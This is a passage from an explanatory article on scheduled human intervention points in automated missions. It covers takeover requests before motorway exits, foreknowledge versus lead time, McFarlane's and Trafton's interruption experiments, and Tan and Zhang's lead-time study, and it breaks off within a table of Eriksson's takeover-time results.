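# Scheduled human intervention points in automated missions and their effects on operator performance

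## What a scheduled intervention point is

A scheduled intervention point is a moment or stage in an automated mission, fixed in advance, at which a person must take part. Many automated systems work for long stretches without human help but still need a person at certain moments. A car that steers itself on a motorway needs a driver when it exits. Controllers may need to approve a spacecraft's engine burn, and a drone may need someone to judge whether the shape in a photograph is a truck. A call for human help that the operator could not foresee is an unscheduled request.

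One trip can contain both. Suppose a driver joins a motorway, switches on an automated lane-keeping system and starts a film on the dashboard screen. Her exit is forty minutes away, and the system cannot handle it. After twenty minutes, a sensor stops working and the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control immediately. She drives by hand until the sensor recovers, switches the system back on, and takes over again at the exit.

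*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers lane-keeping systems at speeds up to 130 km/h, classifies a highway exit as a "planned event", a situation known in advance that requires a takeover request (which the regulation calls a "transition demand"). The car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings are "unplanned events", which designers can expect on some trips without knowing when they will occur. For these, and for a failed sensor, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

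If nobody responds, the regulation also requires the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request, strengthen the warning within the first four, and then begin a manoeuvre that ends in a stop. The car may begin stopping at once only after a severe failure, such as the loss of an electronic control unit. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², normally the firmest rate the manoeuvre aims for, takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. A car that held its speed until it began braking would therefore have to issue the request at least 520 metres, or 19 seconds, before the exit.

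### Three kinds of point

At the exit the driver takes control. She needs to know the current traffic, her speed and her lane. She can fail by taking over too slowly or by steering badly in the first seconds.

When the operator's task is to approve a step, she accepts or refuses a proposal, such as a new flight path or a command that would delete files, and the automation carries out the step if she accepts. To catch a bad proposal, she needs the reasons for it and some evidence independent of it. Speed may hardly matter here, since quickly approving a faulty proposal is worse than taking longer to refuse it.

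Supplying a judgement or data is a narrower task still. The automation lacks one item, such as the identity of an object in an image or a reading its sensors cannot take, and continues once the operator provides it. The operator may need to know little about the rest of the mission, although the right answer sometimes depends on context that the question leaves out. A single intervention point can also involve more than one kind of intervention. For example, a controller who refuses to approve an automated docking may have to fly it herself.

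### What the operator knows, and whether the system can wait

The two most important properties of an intervention point are foreknowledge and the default action. Foreknowledge means that the operator knows, before any request, that a point is coming and when. The default action is what the system does if nobody acts at the point, whether it holds, stops or carries on.

The consequences of a late or missing human response depend on the system's default action. A software agent that waits for someone to approve its next command usually loses only time. The lane-keeping car is already moving and cannot wait, so it stops, and a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard. Some systems proceed unless a person objects, so silence counts as consent, and an operator who forgets such a point may never learn that it has passed. Saying that a point "requires approval" is therefore incomplete without saying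 what the system does if no approval comes.

Foreknowledge is harder to define, partly because published classifications of control transitions treat it unevenly. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) sorts transitions into six types by who initiates them, who is in control afterwards, and whether they are optional or mandatory. The motorway exit and the failed sensor fall into the same type, because in both cases the automation initiates a mandatory transfer that leaves the driver in control. Lu and colleagues identify this type as critical for safety because the driver may be unprepared. Drivers ought to be better prepared for an exit than for a fault, but the classification does not separate transitions by preparedness.

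Other classifications do include a scheduled category. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener (2017) divide handovers to the driver into scheduled, imminent and driver-initiated, and they give scheduled handovers a preparation phase before the request. They also complained that researchers had neglected scheduled transfers, although an ordinary motorway trip contains at least two. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* separates scheduled handovers from emergency and non-emergency ones. Including urgency is sensible because a sensor fault in a bend is a very different problem from one on an empty straight road, even though both are unscheduled.

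Newer reference texts are no more uniform. FAME's *Takeover* (2025), a glossary entry from a European project on automated mobility, defines takeover as a transfer of the driving task in either direction and does not mention planning. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by an automotive security firm, those rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user", someone ready to resume control, from features that do not. This distinction does not establish whether the user can anticipate a request to resume control.

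China's recommended standard *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) does define a "planned takeover event". It is an event of which the driving system is aware in advance and for which it must send a request, for example reaching the edge of its operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions for which its makers designed it. (China published a mandatory successor on 30 July 2026, to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*.)

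That definition refers to the machine's awareness. The UN definition leaves open who has the advance knowledge, and the UN rules set a latest moment for the transition demand without requiring the car to notify the driver of the exit any sooner. A driver on an unfamiliar route she did not study can therefore be completely surprised by a planned event. So when a regulation or the description of an experiment calls an event "planned", that does not establish that the operator knew about it in advance. Establishing this requires finding out what the operator knew, either from her own plans or from a display or message that gave advance notice, such as a countdown or a timeline.

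### Foreknowledge and lead time

Lead time is the time between the takeover request and the deadline for the person to act. It is easily confused with foreknowledge because the two tend to occur together. A car with the exit in its route data can display a countdown for half an hour and also issue its request early, while a car with a failed sensor can do neither.

They are nonetheless independent. A driver may know for half an hour that she must take over at a certain exit and then get a request only five seconds before she has to act. Another may have no idea that anything is coming and get twenty seconds. An experiment that separates the variables needs both of those drivers, along with the two more familiar ones:

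| | Request 5 s before the deadline | Request 20 s before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice | A | B |
| Countdown from the start of the drive | C | D |

The road event, the traffic, the request signal and the side task (whatever the operator does while the automation needs no help) stay the same in all four cells. A study that compares "scheduled" with "unscheduled" takeovers often amounts to comparing D with A. If *T* stands for the average result in a cell, say seconds to resume control, then

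*T*(A) − *T*(D) = [*T*(A) − *T*(C)] + [*T*(C) − *T*(D)].

The first bracket is the effect of foreknowledge when lead time is short, and the second is the effect of lead time for drivers who have foreknowledge. Without cell C, researchers cannot tell how much of the total comes from each. With all four cells, they can also test whether foreknowledge matters less when lead time is long, by comparing A − C with B − D. It plausibly does, since a driver with twenty seconds can do much of her preparation after the request.

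In this design, drivers without notice must not be able to work out the timing, so the event has to come at different moments on different drives. Even then, only a driver's first request is likely to be a real surprise. The countdown must show the time remaining without prompting action, or it becomes a takeover request with a very long lead time. A driver in cell C may already have her hands on the wheel when the request sounds. Her response will then look almost instantaneous although she spent a minute getting ready, so the experimenters need to record what she did both before and after the request.

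### What foreknowledge might do

An operator who knows when she will be needed should be able to finish other work, or at least bring it to a convenient break. Wintersberger and colleagues treat suspending the side task as a separate phase with mental and physical parts, because a driver may have to put down food or turn her seat before she can do anything else. The operator could also gather information early, by checking the mirrors or reading back through a log. At an approval point, she could rehearse the decision, for instance by settling beforehand which readings would lead her to refuse. If these hypotheses are right, foreknowledge should improve the quality of the response as well as its speed.

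Giving notice does not guarantee any of this. Wintersberger and colleagues point out that a driver may ignore a notification that comes too early and choose her own moment to start preparing. They want the notice period to be long enough for her to regain awareness without stress and short enough for her to accept it, but they do not specify how many seconds that is.

Operators may pay less attention between scheduled points. A driver who believes that nothing will happen until the exit has a reason to stop watching the road. The harm would then appear when a sensor fails in minute twenty, not at the exit, and an experiment that measures only the scheduled takeover would miss it. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments which found that a higher degree of automation brings worse side effects, such as impaired performance when the automation fails. That makes the worry reasonable,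 but the meta-analysis concerned how much the machine does, not schedules, so it cannot show whether scheduling causes inattention.

Operators can also forget a scheduled intervention. Psychologists call remembering to do a planned task at the right time prospective memory, and it is probably weakest when no signal marks the moment. In a car, a takeover request largely solves this problem by prompting the driver, but a crew that must remember a check on its own gets no such prompt.

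Operators may also approve a proposal without checking it. People who accept what automation proposes without adequate scrutiny show automation bias, and a regular approval point that has ended in "yes" fifty times in a row seems likely to produce it. Rehearsal could make this worse if the operator has made up her mind before the evidence arrives. Planned checks failed on both the cruise ship Royal Majesty and Northwest Airlines flight 188.

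### Measures

Takeover time is the time between a takeover request and the person resuming control, but the literature uses the term loosely. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and traced the inconsistencies to 73 of them. An influential 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues used "take-over time" for lead time, which is how much warning the driver received, while later standards use it for the driver's response. "A takeover time of seven seconds" can therefore mean either that drivers had seven seconds of warning or that they took seven seconds to resume control.

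The international standard that Maggi and colleagues review keeps these apart. It calls the interval from request to critical event the total time budget, and it adds an intervention time, which the driver spends on the manoeuvre itself after resuming control. What remains is a margin:

remaining time = total time budget − (takeover time + intervention time).

A driver with a time budget of ten seconds who takes three seconds to resume control and four to change lanes has three seconds to spare. Averages of such times can mislead because, as Wintersberger and colleagues note, the slowest drivers matter for safety, so a study should report the maximum or a high percentile.

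A driver can have her hands on the wheel without being fully in control, so the quality of control after a handover has to be measured separately. Wintersberger and colleagues call a handover "sufficient" once the driver is physically able to drive, which an experimenter might detect from a two-degree turn of the steering wheel or a brake pedal pressed to five per cent. They call it "full" only when she has regained complete awareness of the situation. They suggest assessing this by tracking whether she has looked at the road and the mirrors, and whether her steering and speed have settled, but they had no agreed threshold for "settled".

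Situation awareness means perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. At the exit, a driver with situation awareness would see a lorry in the right-hand lane, realise that it blocks the way to the slip road, and expect it to stay there for the next few seconds. This differs from being available to drive, which the United Nations regulation requires the car to confirm from at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, within the previous thirty seconds. A driver absorbed in a film could meet that requirement without having noticed the lorry.

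A freeze probe measures situation awareness more directly. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays, and asks questions at all three levels: where the nearest vehicles were, which of them was closing in, and what would have happened next. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's records, and the score is usually the share that were correct. Mica Endsley, the engineer who defined the three levels, developed the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique.

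The method suits simulators because researchers can't pause real traffic. It partly tests memory, because the operator answers after the scene has disappeared. In studies of scheduled points, the timing of the freeze affects what it measures. A freeze just before the takeover request measures what the operator found out because she knew the request was coming, while a freeze some seconds after the request also captures what she noticed in response to it. If the freezes come at regular times, operators will prepare for them, and the freezes become scheduled intervention points themselves.

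Workload ratings record how demanding operators found the task. The usual questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, asks them to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers generally give it after a run, so the ratings can miss ten seconds of very high workload at the end of a quiet half hour.

For approval and judgement points, the central measure is whether the operator decided correctly, so experimenters need cases where they know the right answer. The overall percentage of correct decisions can be misleading. If five proposals in a hundred are faulty, an operator who approves everything is right 95 per cent of the time but catches none of the faults. Experimenters therefore need to count faulty proposals accepted and sound proposals refused separately.

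## Interruptions at fixed times in the laboratory

The first experiment to compare a fixed schedule with other ways of interrupting a person used a video game. In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) gave 36 volunteers, mostly students from an engineering school, two tasks that competed for one screen.

The main task was a game that never paused. Diplomats jumped from an overrun embassy, and the player moved a team of stretcher-bearers left and right to bounce each jumper three times on the way to a waiting truck. If the player missed any bounce, the jumper was lost. Each trial lasted four and a half minutes and contained 59 jumpers. A jumper took about 14 seconds from leaving the building to the third bounce, and a new one jumped every 4.6 seconds on average, so a player who missed nobody had about three in the air at any time.

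The interruptions were matching tasks in which a coloured shape appeared and the player chose which of two other shapes matched it, sometimes by colour and sometimes by shape. Eighty arrived per trial, at random times. While on the screen, each task completely hid the game, but the diplomats kept falling behind it.

### Four ways to interrupt a game

The four versions of the program differed in when the matching tasks appeared. In the immediate version, each task took over the screen as soon as it arrived. In the negotiated version, a 150-millisecond flash announced each task, and the player chose when to open it and could return to the game with tasks still waiting. The mediated version counted the jumpers on the screen and held tasks back while the count was high, although it let no more than about six pile up. The scheduled version held every task without telling the player and switched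 to the waiting tasks every 25 seconds. Except in the negotiated version, players had to clear all waiting tasks before they could see the game again.

Every participant practised for an hour and then played all four versions, as well as the game alone and the matching task alone. McFarlane ranked the versions by each person's results and ran his tests on the ranks, so a few gifted players could not dominate the outcome.

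| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpers saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest switches between the jobs | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Fewest wrong matches | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Matches completed | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Shortest delay from a task's arrival to its completion | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Speed of each match once on the screen | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
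| Fewest stray key presses | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |

One participant saved 80 of 118 jumpers over two trials with no interruptions, 65 in the negotiated version, 46 in both the immediate and the mediated versions, and 39 in the scheduled version. This order agrees with the result for the whole group.

No method was best on every measure because the two tasks competed for the players' time. Players had to turn away from the stretcher-bearers to match shapes, and the method of interruption could only change how they divided their time between the two. Immediate interruptions got the matches done promptly but hurt performance in the game. Players who could negotiate put the game first and delayed the matches. *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999), an earlier report of the same experiment, says that they were simply putting the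 matches off and did not use the delay to match more carefully.

### What the fixed schedule gained and lost

Eighty tasks in 270 seconds come to about seven in each 25-second interval. If each task took one second, the game would disappear for about seven seconds at a time, long enough for almost every jumper in the air to reach a bounce point unseen. A one-second gap in the immediate version would often fall harmlessly between bounces. The one-second figure is an assumption, but these longer gaps are a plausible reason why players lost so many diplomats under the schedule.

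The late and missing matches have a more mechanical explanation, which is that switches came only every 25 seconds. A task that arrived at a random moment therefore waited 12.5 seconds on average, however quick the player was. If the clock started with the trial, the last switch came at 250 seconds, and players could not complete any task that arrived after they had cleared that final group. McFarlane acknowledges that players had no direct control over the delay, the number of unfinished matches or the number of switches, except when they could negotiate, so the schedule's advantage in the number of switches was also built into the design.

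The remaining gains are in speed and accuracy on the matching task. The 1999 report concluded that the schedule "paid a heavy price" on everything except switching. That seems too harsh even on the report's own data, because players got a smaller share of their matches wrong under the schedule than under immediate interruption. The 2002 article added three measures, and the schedule did well on two, matching speed and stray key presses.

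These gains may have come partly from the schedule's grouping of the matches. Someone who does seven in a row has to get used to the new job only once, and would probably work faster per match even if the groups arrived at irregular times. Foreknowledge may also have helped. Players ranked the scheduled and negotiated versions as the most predictable, and they tended to match faster and press fewer wrong keys in the versions they found more predictable, though predictability had no relation to the number of jumpers saved. But the program displayed no clock and gave no alert before a switch, so players had to sense 25 seconds passing while they tried to save jumpers.

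The experiment varied predictability and grouping at the same time. A fifth version could have separated their effects by releasing the waiting tasks at irregular intervals averaging 25 seconds. Any advantage of the regular schedule over that version would have come from knowing when the switch was due.

McFarlane's schedule also differs from a planned motorway exit because it delayed requests. His matching tasks arrived unpredictably, and the program held them and released them at intervals. Telling a driver about an exit in advance delays nothing. The losses in promptness and completeness are therefore a warning about designs that hold requests in this way, as some designs for drone operators do, but not a reason to conceal the time of an event that the mission itself has fixed.

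### Preparing during a short warning

McFarlane interrupted players at regular intervals without warning. In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (2003), Trafton, Altmann and colleagues interrupted people at random times and warned some of them beforehand. Their experiment varied lead time, but nobody could predict the interruptions from a schedule.

The researchers were interested in how people return to a task after an interruption, which can matter a great deal. McFarlane cites an accident at Detroit, unrelated to flight 188, in which an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew during the preflight checklist. The crew never returned to the checklist, took off with the flaps wrongly set, and crashed.

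The participants were 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory. Their main task was to plan attacks on three targets by choosing tanks, fuel and munitions, all of which used up resources. Ten times in each of three 20-minute sessions, the computer replaced this task for about 30 seconds with a simulated radar display, on which they had to classify approaching objects as hostile or neutral. Before the radar display appeared, eight participants saw a small window containing a pair of eyes, which flashed briefly and stayed on the screen for eight seconds while the keyboard and mouse were frozen. The other nine went straight to the radar display. All 17 talked aloud throughout so that the experimenters could hear what they were trying to remember.

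Participants prepared in two ways, though nobody had told either group that preparing might help. In 62 per cent of the recorded remarks they set a goal for their return, such as cutting the munitions on an overloaded tank. In the other 38 per cent they rehearsed the current state of the task, such as how far a tank had to travel. About four-fifths of the remarks concerned something visible on the screen. The warned participants prepared for an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for the unwarned, who had to prepare while classifying radar objects.

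Trafton and colleagues explain the benefit with a model of memory in which the most active item comes to mind. They approximate activation as

activation = ln(*n* / √*T*),

where *n* is the number of times the person has called the item to mind and *T* is the time since she first formed it. Suppose that she thinks of a goal ten times in the last second before the interruption, about the fastest rate the model allows, and then works on something else for 30 seconds. With *T* in seconds, the goal's activation on her return is ln(10/√31), or about 0.6. Had she thought of it only once, it would be about −1.7.

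Rehearsal may still not be enough to bring the old goal back to mind. A goal from the interrupting task that she had used five times in the last two seconds would have an activation of ln(5/√2), about 1.3, and would come to mind first. According to the model, she therefore also needs a cue, something on the display that she associates with the old goal and that raises its activation when she sees it. The experimenters had deliberately removed two obvious cues by moving the cursor to a corner and deactivating every window.

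In the first session, the warned group resumed the main task about four seconds faster. By the second session the advantage was no longer statistically significant, because the unwarned group had improved while the warned group stayed about the same. With only 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller advantage that persisted. The warning froze the controls for eight seconds and saved about four at best, so it isn't worthwhile if time is all that matters. Trafton and colleagues predict from their model that a warning of one or two seconds would work as well, but they did not test this. In their pilot tests, a countdown timer seemed to distract people from preparing, though a countdown in a car runs for much longer and has a different purpose.

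*Interruptions in the Tower of London task* used a different main task, a puzzle that people solve by planning a sequence of moves, with simple verbal reasoning problems as the interruptions. Again, people resumed the puzzle faster when an alert gave them a short time to prepare for the interruption.

At a scheduled intervention point, the operator has to prepare for the intervention as well as for resuming the old task, and the intervention is usually more important. The radar task corresponds to the intervention, and the warning made no reliable difference to performance on it. In the first session, warned participants took 3.3 seconds per object and got 82 per cent right, while unwarned participants took 3.2 seconds and got 88 per cent right. Warnings may still help with other interventions. These participants had little to prepare because they already knew the classification rules and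 could not inspect the objects early, whereas a driver given eight seconds' warning can use the time to look at the road.

The two kinds of preparation may also help each other. *Tasks Interrupted* reports that people who expect to be short of time when they return to unfinished work do worse on the interrupting task, because part of their attention stays on that work. A "ready-to-resume" plan reduces the effect. If this holds for operators, using some of the notice before an intervention to write down where they stopped the side task would help them perform the intervention.

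### Clock time or task stage

A designer can set an intervention point by the clock ("at 14:30") or by a stage of the work ("after the second waypoint"). Research on interruptions gives some reason to prefer stages, at least if the stage is part of the person's own task. Trafton and colleagues cite office studies in which people tended to reach a sensible stopping point before turning to an interruption.

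In 2004 Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey modelled where people perceive one step of a computer task as ending and the next as beginning, used the models to predict good and bad moments for an interruption, and then interrupted people at those moments. The timing affected people's emotional state and how favourably they judged the system. These effects matter to whether people will put up with a system, but an effect on correct decisions would be a stronger reason for placing a safety-critical intervention point at a particular moment.

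In McFarlane's data, players tended to save more jumpers and match faster in the versions where they felt less busy at the start of an interruption. This is only a correlation, and the version that let players choose when to handle interruptions probably accounts for much of it.

Good moments to interrupt were hard to detect automatically. McFarlane's mediator treated a nearly empty screen as a lull, but the screen also emptied when diplomats fell unseen while the player was busy matching shapes. When the player came back to the game, the mediator interrupted again. McFarlane suggests measuring how often diplomats jump instead of how many are still in the air, so that the mediator would not mistake the player's failures for spare time.

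An intervention point set between two stages of an automated mission may not fall between two stages of the operator's side task. For example, a drone may reach its second waypoint while the operator is in the middle of an email. The experiments on good moments to interrupt concern the side task. The advantage of using mission stages is that the operator can follow progress towards the intervention point, even if a headwind delays it.

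Where the timing is flexible, a designer could combine these ideas by announcing a two-minute window, letting the operator take over at a convenient break within it, and requesting the takeover only if she has not acted by the end. The deadline would limit the procrastination that McFarlane saw when people could negotiate. He did not test such a combination, although three of his participants suggested letting the player overrule the mediator.

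### From the game to the mission

McFarlane told his players that the game and the matching were equally important, whereas an operator's side task matters much less than the intervention. An operator can also pause some side tasks, such as a film watched while the car drives itself. The schedule's worst result, the diplomats lost in the game, therefore applies least to automated missions. A delayed match is more like a late intervention, but much of that delay came from saving up the matching tasks.

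The interruptions were also very short. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people were slower to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions, but they measured the effect only for interruptions of up to one minute. An operator may have left the mission to the automation for several hours, and her memory of its last state may be out of date as well as faint, because the mission has continued in the meantime.

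Mistakes had little consequence in the experiment. Losing one diplomat did not affect the next, and McFarlane concedes that results might differ if the tasks depended on one another. On a real mission, one wrong approval can change every later decision. Operators with more to lose might prepare more thoroughly than people playing for a flat $20, or they might refuse to leave a task unfinished.

Differences in expertise are the hardest to allow for. Trafton's unwarned participants caught up after one session, but they had practised being interrupted ten times in 20 minutes. An operator who has to intervene only once a shift gets no such practice, so the result may not mean that trained operators can do without a warning. McFarlane also found that players who first used the program with full control of the game, either uninterrupted or able to negotiate when interruptions came, saved more jumpers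 in every version, even after an hour of practice on all of them. He suspects that they had formed better strategies at the start and kept them.

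## How much notice drivers need before a planned highway exit

A planned exit is in the car's route data from the start of the trip, so designers can choose almost any lead time for the takeover request. Most experiments on exits have used a single lead time, between 10 and 60 seconds, so they cannot show whether another would have worked better. Tan and Zhang (2022) compared twelve lead times in *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers’ situation awareness*.

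### Twelve lead times and a phone game

Thirty-one licensed drivers took part from home because the pandemic had ruled out laboratory work. A technical fault spoiled one driver's data, and the remaining 30 drivers had an average age of 29. Each completed twelve simulated drives with different lead times, from 6 to 60 seconds, in random order.

During each drive, the participant played 2048, a number puzzle, on a phone and tried for the highest score. Meanwhile, the computer showed still pictures of a navigation map and a speedometer and played engine noise. Then a tone sounded, and a recorded voice gave the distance to the exit and asked the participant to take over. A video of the road began, with the car already in the exit lane. The participant pressed the space bar once she believed she could take control and leave the motorway safely. If she pressed it after the car had reached the exit,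 she had missed the exit.

The key press also triggered a freeze probe, in which the video stopped and twelve questions appeared. They covered all three levels of situation awareness for the car ahead, a car in the next lane, the participant's own speed and her turn signal. For speed, for example, she had to say how fast the car was going, whether that was right for the exit, and whether she now needed to brake. She also marked on a line how far the car had gone and rated the request on several nine-point scales.

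After a drive or two, participants must have realised that every drive ended in an exit, but they had no countdown. The experiment therefore varied lead time while keeping their foreknowledge of the exit roughly constant.

| Lead time | Exit layout | Made the exit | Mean takeover time (standard deviation) | Awareness questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Lane becomes exit | 90% | 4.5 s (1.4) | 63.6% |
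| 8 s | Ramp branches off | 67% | 7.0 s (2.1) | 57.1% |
| 10 s | Lane becomes exit | 97% | 7.2 s (2.2) | 63.4% |
| 12 s | Ramp branches off | 93% | 8.2 s (3.2) | 69.4% |
| 14 s | Lane becomes exit | 97% | 9.9 s (3.3) | 68.7% |
| 16 s | Ramp branches off | 83% | 11.0 s (4.4) | 84.0% |
| 18 s | Lane becomes exit | 97% | 11.6 s (4.5) | 77.9% |
| 20 s | Ramp branches off | 90% | 12.8 s (5.5) | 72.2% |
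| 25 s | Lane becomes exit | 97% | 15.1 s (6.7) | 72.9% |
| 30 s | Ramp branches off | 93% | 17.0 s (9.6) | 75.0% |
| 45 s | Lane becomes exit | 90% | 22.0 s (15.7) | 73.7% |
| 60 s | Ramp branches off | 90% | 26.8 s (23.3) | 67.3% |

The awareness scores exclude drives in which the participant missed the exit. They rose from 63.6 per cent with 6 seconds' notice to 84.0 per cent with 16 seconds, then fell to 67.3 per cent with 60 seconds. The decline came mostly from the harder questions. With 60 seconds' notice, participants correctly answered 80 per cent of the questions about what was visible but only 56 per cent of those about what it meant, the lowest comprehension score at any lead time.

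Tan and Zhang recommend 16 to 30 seconds of notice based on awareness alone, and 25 to 30 seconds when they also consider ratings of readiness, workload and trust. Participants judged 12 to 18 seconds about right, 25 seconds a little early and 30 seconds clearly early. In their conclusion, Tan and Zhang give a third range, 16 to 18 seconds. Their three ranges seem to differ in how much weight they give to a driver's knowledge of the road and to her feeling of being ready, and it isn't clear what the right balance is.

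### Why more time need not help

Drivers decide when to act on a takeover request, and participants spent part of any extra time waiting. Each additional second of lead time delayed the takeover by 0.41 seconds on average, so increasing the lead time from 16 to 30 seconds added eight seconds of margin rather than fourteen.

Tan and Zhang had predicted something like this. They supposed that a driver needs some minimum time to understand the situation. If she had less than that, she would wait until the last moment to learn as much as she could, and every extra second would improve her awareness. If she had more, she could put off the takeover, and with a great deal more she might go back to her game.

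As expected, awareness stopped improving at lead times of about 16 seconds, but participants did not wait as consistently as expected. They held out until nearly the last moment only at the shortest lead times. At lead times between 8 and 16 seconds, some took over with time to spare while they still had a poor grasp of what was around them, so their awareness was limited by how they used the time.

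With 60 seconds' notice, the standard deviation of the takeover time was nearly as large as its mean. This suggests that some people reacted within seconds while others waited until the exit was close. Neither group would have scored well, because the early group had looked at the road only briefly, up to a mile from the exit, and the late group may have spent most of the minute on the puzzle. Tan and Zhang did not track where participants looked, so this is a guess.

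Their statistical model gives a kinder picture of long lead times, in which awareness levels off after 16 seconds and does not fall. The difference comes from an adjustment for how close the car was to the exit when the participant took over. Scores rose by about 0.56 percentage points for each second closer, perhaps partly because on some drives the car switched on its own turn signal ten seconds before the exit. With a 60-second lead time, participants took over with about 33 seconds left, compared with about 9 seconds across all the drives. The adjustment therefore adds roughly

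(33 − 9) × 0.56 ≈ 13 points,

which lifts the 60-second score from 67 to about 80 per cent, close to the score at 16 seconds.

The adjusted figure estimates how much a driver would know if she took over at a typical distance from the exit. But the longer lead time caused participants to take over farther away, so the adjustment removes part of the effect a designer wants to measure. The raw averages are a better guide to what drivers will know when they take control, but they are not a strong argument against a minute's notice. A driver who takes over 33 seconds early can keep looking around as she drives, and the experiment ended at the key press, so it didn't measure what she would notice after that.

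### Who missed the exit

Participants missed the exit in 35 of the 360 drives. Ten of the 30 missed it with 8 seconds' notice, and three missed it with a minute's notice.

Lead time had no significant effect on the chance of missing the exit, although Tan and Zhang appear to have tested only for a steady rise or fall. Participants' habits mattered more. Some tended to leave a wide margin on every drive, and the odds of making the exit rose by about a fifth for each additional second in a participant's average margin. This is partly because a missed exit itself lowers that participant's average. Age, yearly mileage and initial trust in warning systems made no significant difference.

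If the same few drivers tend to respond late however much notice they get, a longer lead time will mostly help drivers who would have made the exit anyway. The late drivers need a second prompt near the exit, or a default action that is safe if they do nothing.

Some participants may have waited too long because they had lost track of the distance. With 60 seconds' notice, participants misjudged the car's position by about 306 metres on average, or 11 seconds of driving at that speed, compared with 42 metres with 6 seconds' notice. As a share of the whole distance, the error was smaller with the longer notice (19 per cent, compared with 32), but a driver who plans to take over at the last moment needs to know when to act. Tan and Zhang suggest showing the remaining distance on a moving display.

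### How far to trust the peak at 16 seconds

Scores rose by 15 points when notice increased from 14 to 16 seconds, then fell by 12 when it increased from 16 to 20. It is hard to see why two more seconds would help so much, or why another four would do harm.

Differences between the drives may explain some of this. Tan and Zhang varied the road to keep it from becoming familiar, but they used each exit layout only with particular lead times. On half of the drives the whole lane turned into the exit, and on the other half a ramp branched off and the driver had to signal. The car was also already at the exit's speed limit on the 16-second drive, whereas it was 10 to 15 mph too fast on the 6-, 45- and 60-second drives. The correct answers about braking were therefore different, and possibly easier, on the 16-second drive.

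Tan and Zhang found that awareness did not differ on average between the two layouts, but averaging over six lead times can easily hide an effect at one of them. They did not report whether missed exits differed between the layouts. Their success rates work out to about 25 missed exits on the drives with a branching ramp and 10 on the others. Participants may have misjudged where the branching ramp began, or thought they could still join it halfway along.

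Five participants missed the exit on the 16-second drive, the second-highest number for any drive, and the awareness average excludes them. If those five had low awareness, excluding them partly explains the peak at 16 seconds. It can't explain all of it, because the same rule excluded ten people at 8 seconds, where the average was lowest.

The absolute scores probably overstate how well ordinary drivers would do. The questions never changed, so participants could learn what to look for, and scores improved after the first two drives. Participants also triggered each freeze themselves, so it never surprised them. Random ordering spread the learning across the twelve lead times, so it should distort comparisons between them less than it distorts the absolute scores.

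A bigger problem is that Tan and Zhang's participants pressed a key instead of driving. They didn't have to steer afterwards, and missing an exit had no consequences. Drivers took over faster in two earlier exit studies that Tan and Zhang review. With 18 seconds' notice, Nobari and colleagues' drivers took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 11.6 seconds for Tan and Zhang's participants. With 30 seconds' notice, Langlois and Soualmi's drivers took 5.1 seconds, compared with 17.0. Drivers in both earlier studies had to change lanes before the exit, which gave them a reason to hurry, but gaps this large still suggest that people put off a takeover much less when they have to drive.

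The broad pattern is more certain than the exact peak. Average awareness was below 70 per cent at all five lead times up to 14 seconds, and above 72 per cent at six of the seven longer ones. This pattern is plausible given a 2017 experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, described by Tan and Zhang, in which people watched video clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then rebuilt the scene. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving at 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20. These viewers didn't have to put down a game or decide when to act, which could account for a difference of several seconds between the experiments. It is reasonable to conclude that 16 seconds' notice is better than 8, but not that it is better than 20.

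A second paper, Tan and Zhang's 2021 conference paper *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, reports the same 30 participants and identical awareness scores, so it does not add independent support. From those scores, it recommends between 16 and 60 seconds of notice. Tan and Zhang also built a computer model of how long drivers take to respond before an exit. In *A Computational Cognitive Model of Driver Response Time*, they argue that models of emergency takeovers may not apply here, because drivers take longer when there is no urgency. Any model of planned exits has to predict when drivers will choose to act as well as how fast they can.

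### Takeovers without a deadline

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, let drivers decide entirely for themselves how long to take to resume control. They noted that researchers had concentrated on emergencies, although routine handovers such as planned exits would be far more frequent. Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), gives the details.

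In Eriksson's study, 26 people drove a simulator built around a Jaguar on a three-lane motorway at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a dashboard symbol prompted them either to resume control or to hand it back. Eriksson told them to comply only when they felt safe, and there was no penalty for taking their time. While the car drove itself, they watched the road on one drive and read *National Geographic* on another.

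| | Median takeover time | Range of the middle half | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 4.6 s | 1.6 s wide | 2.0 s | 25.8 s |
| Reading | 6.1 s | 2.4 s wide | 3.2 s | 21.0 s |

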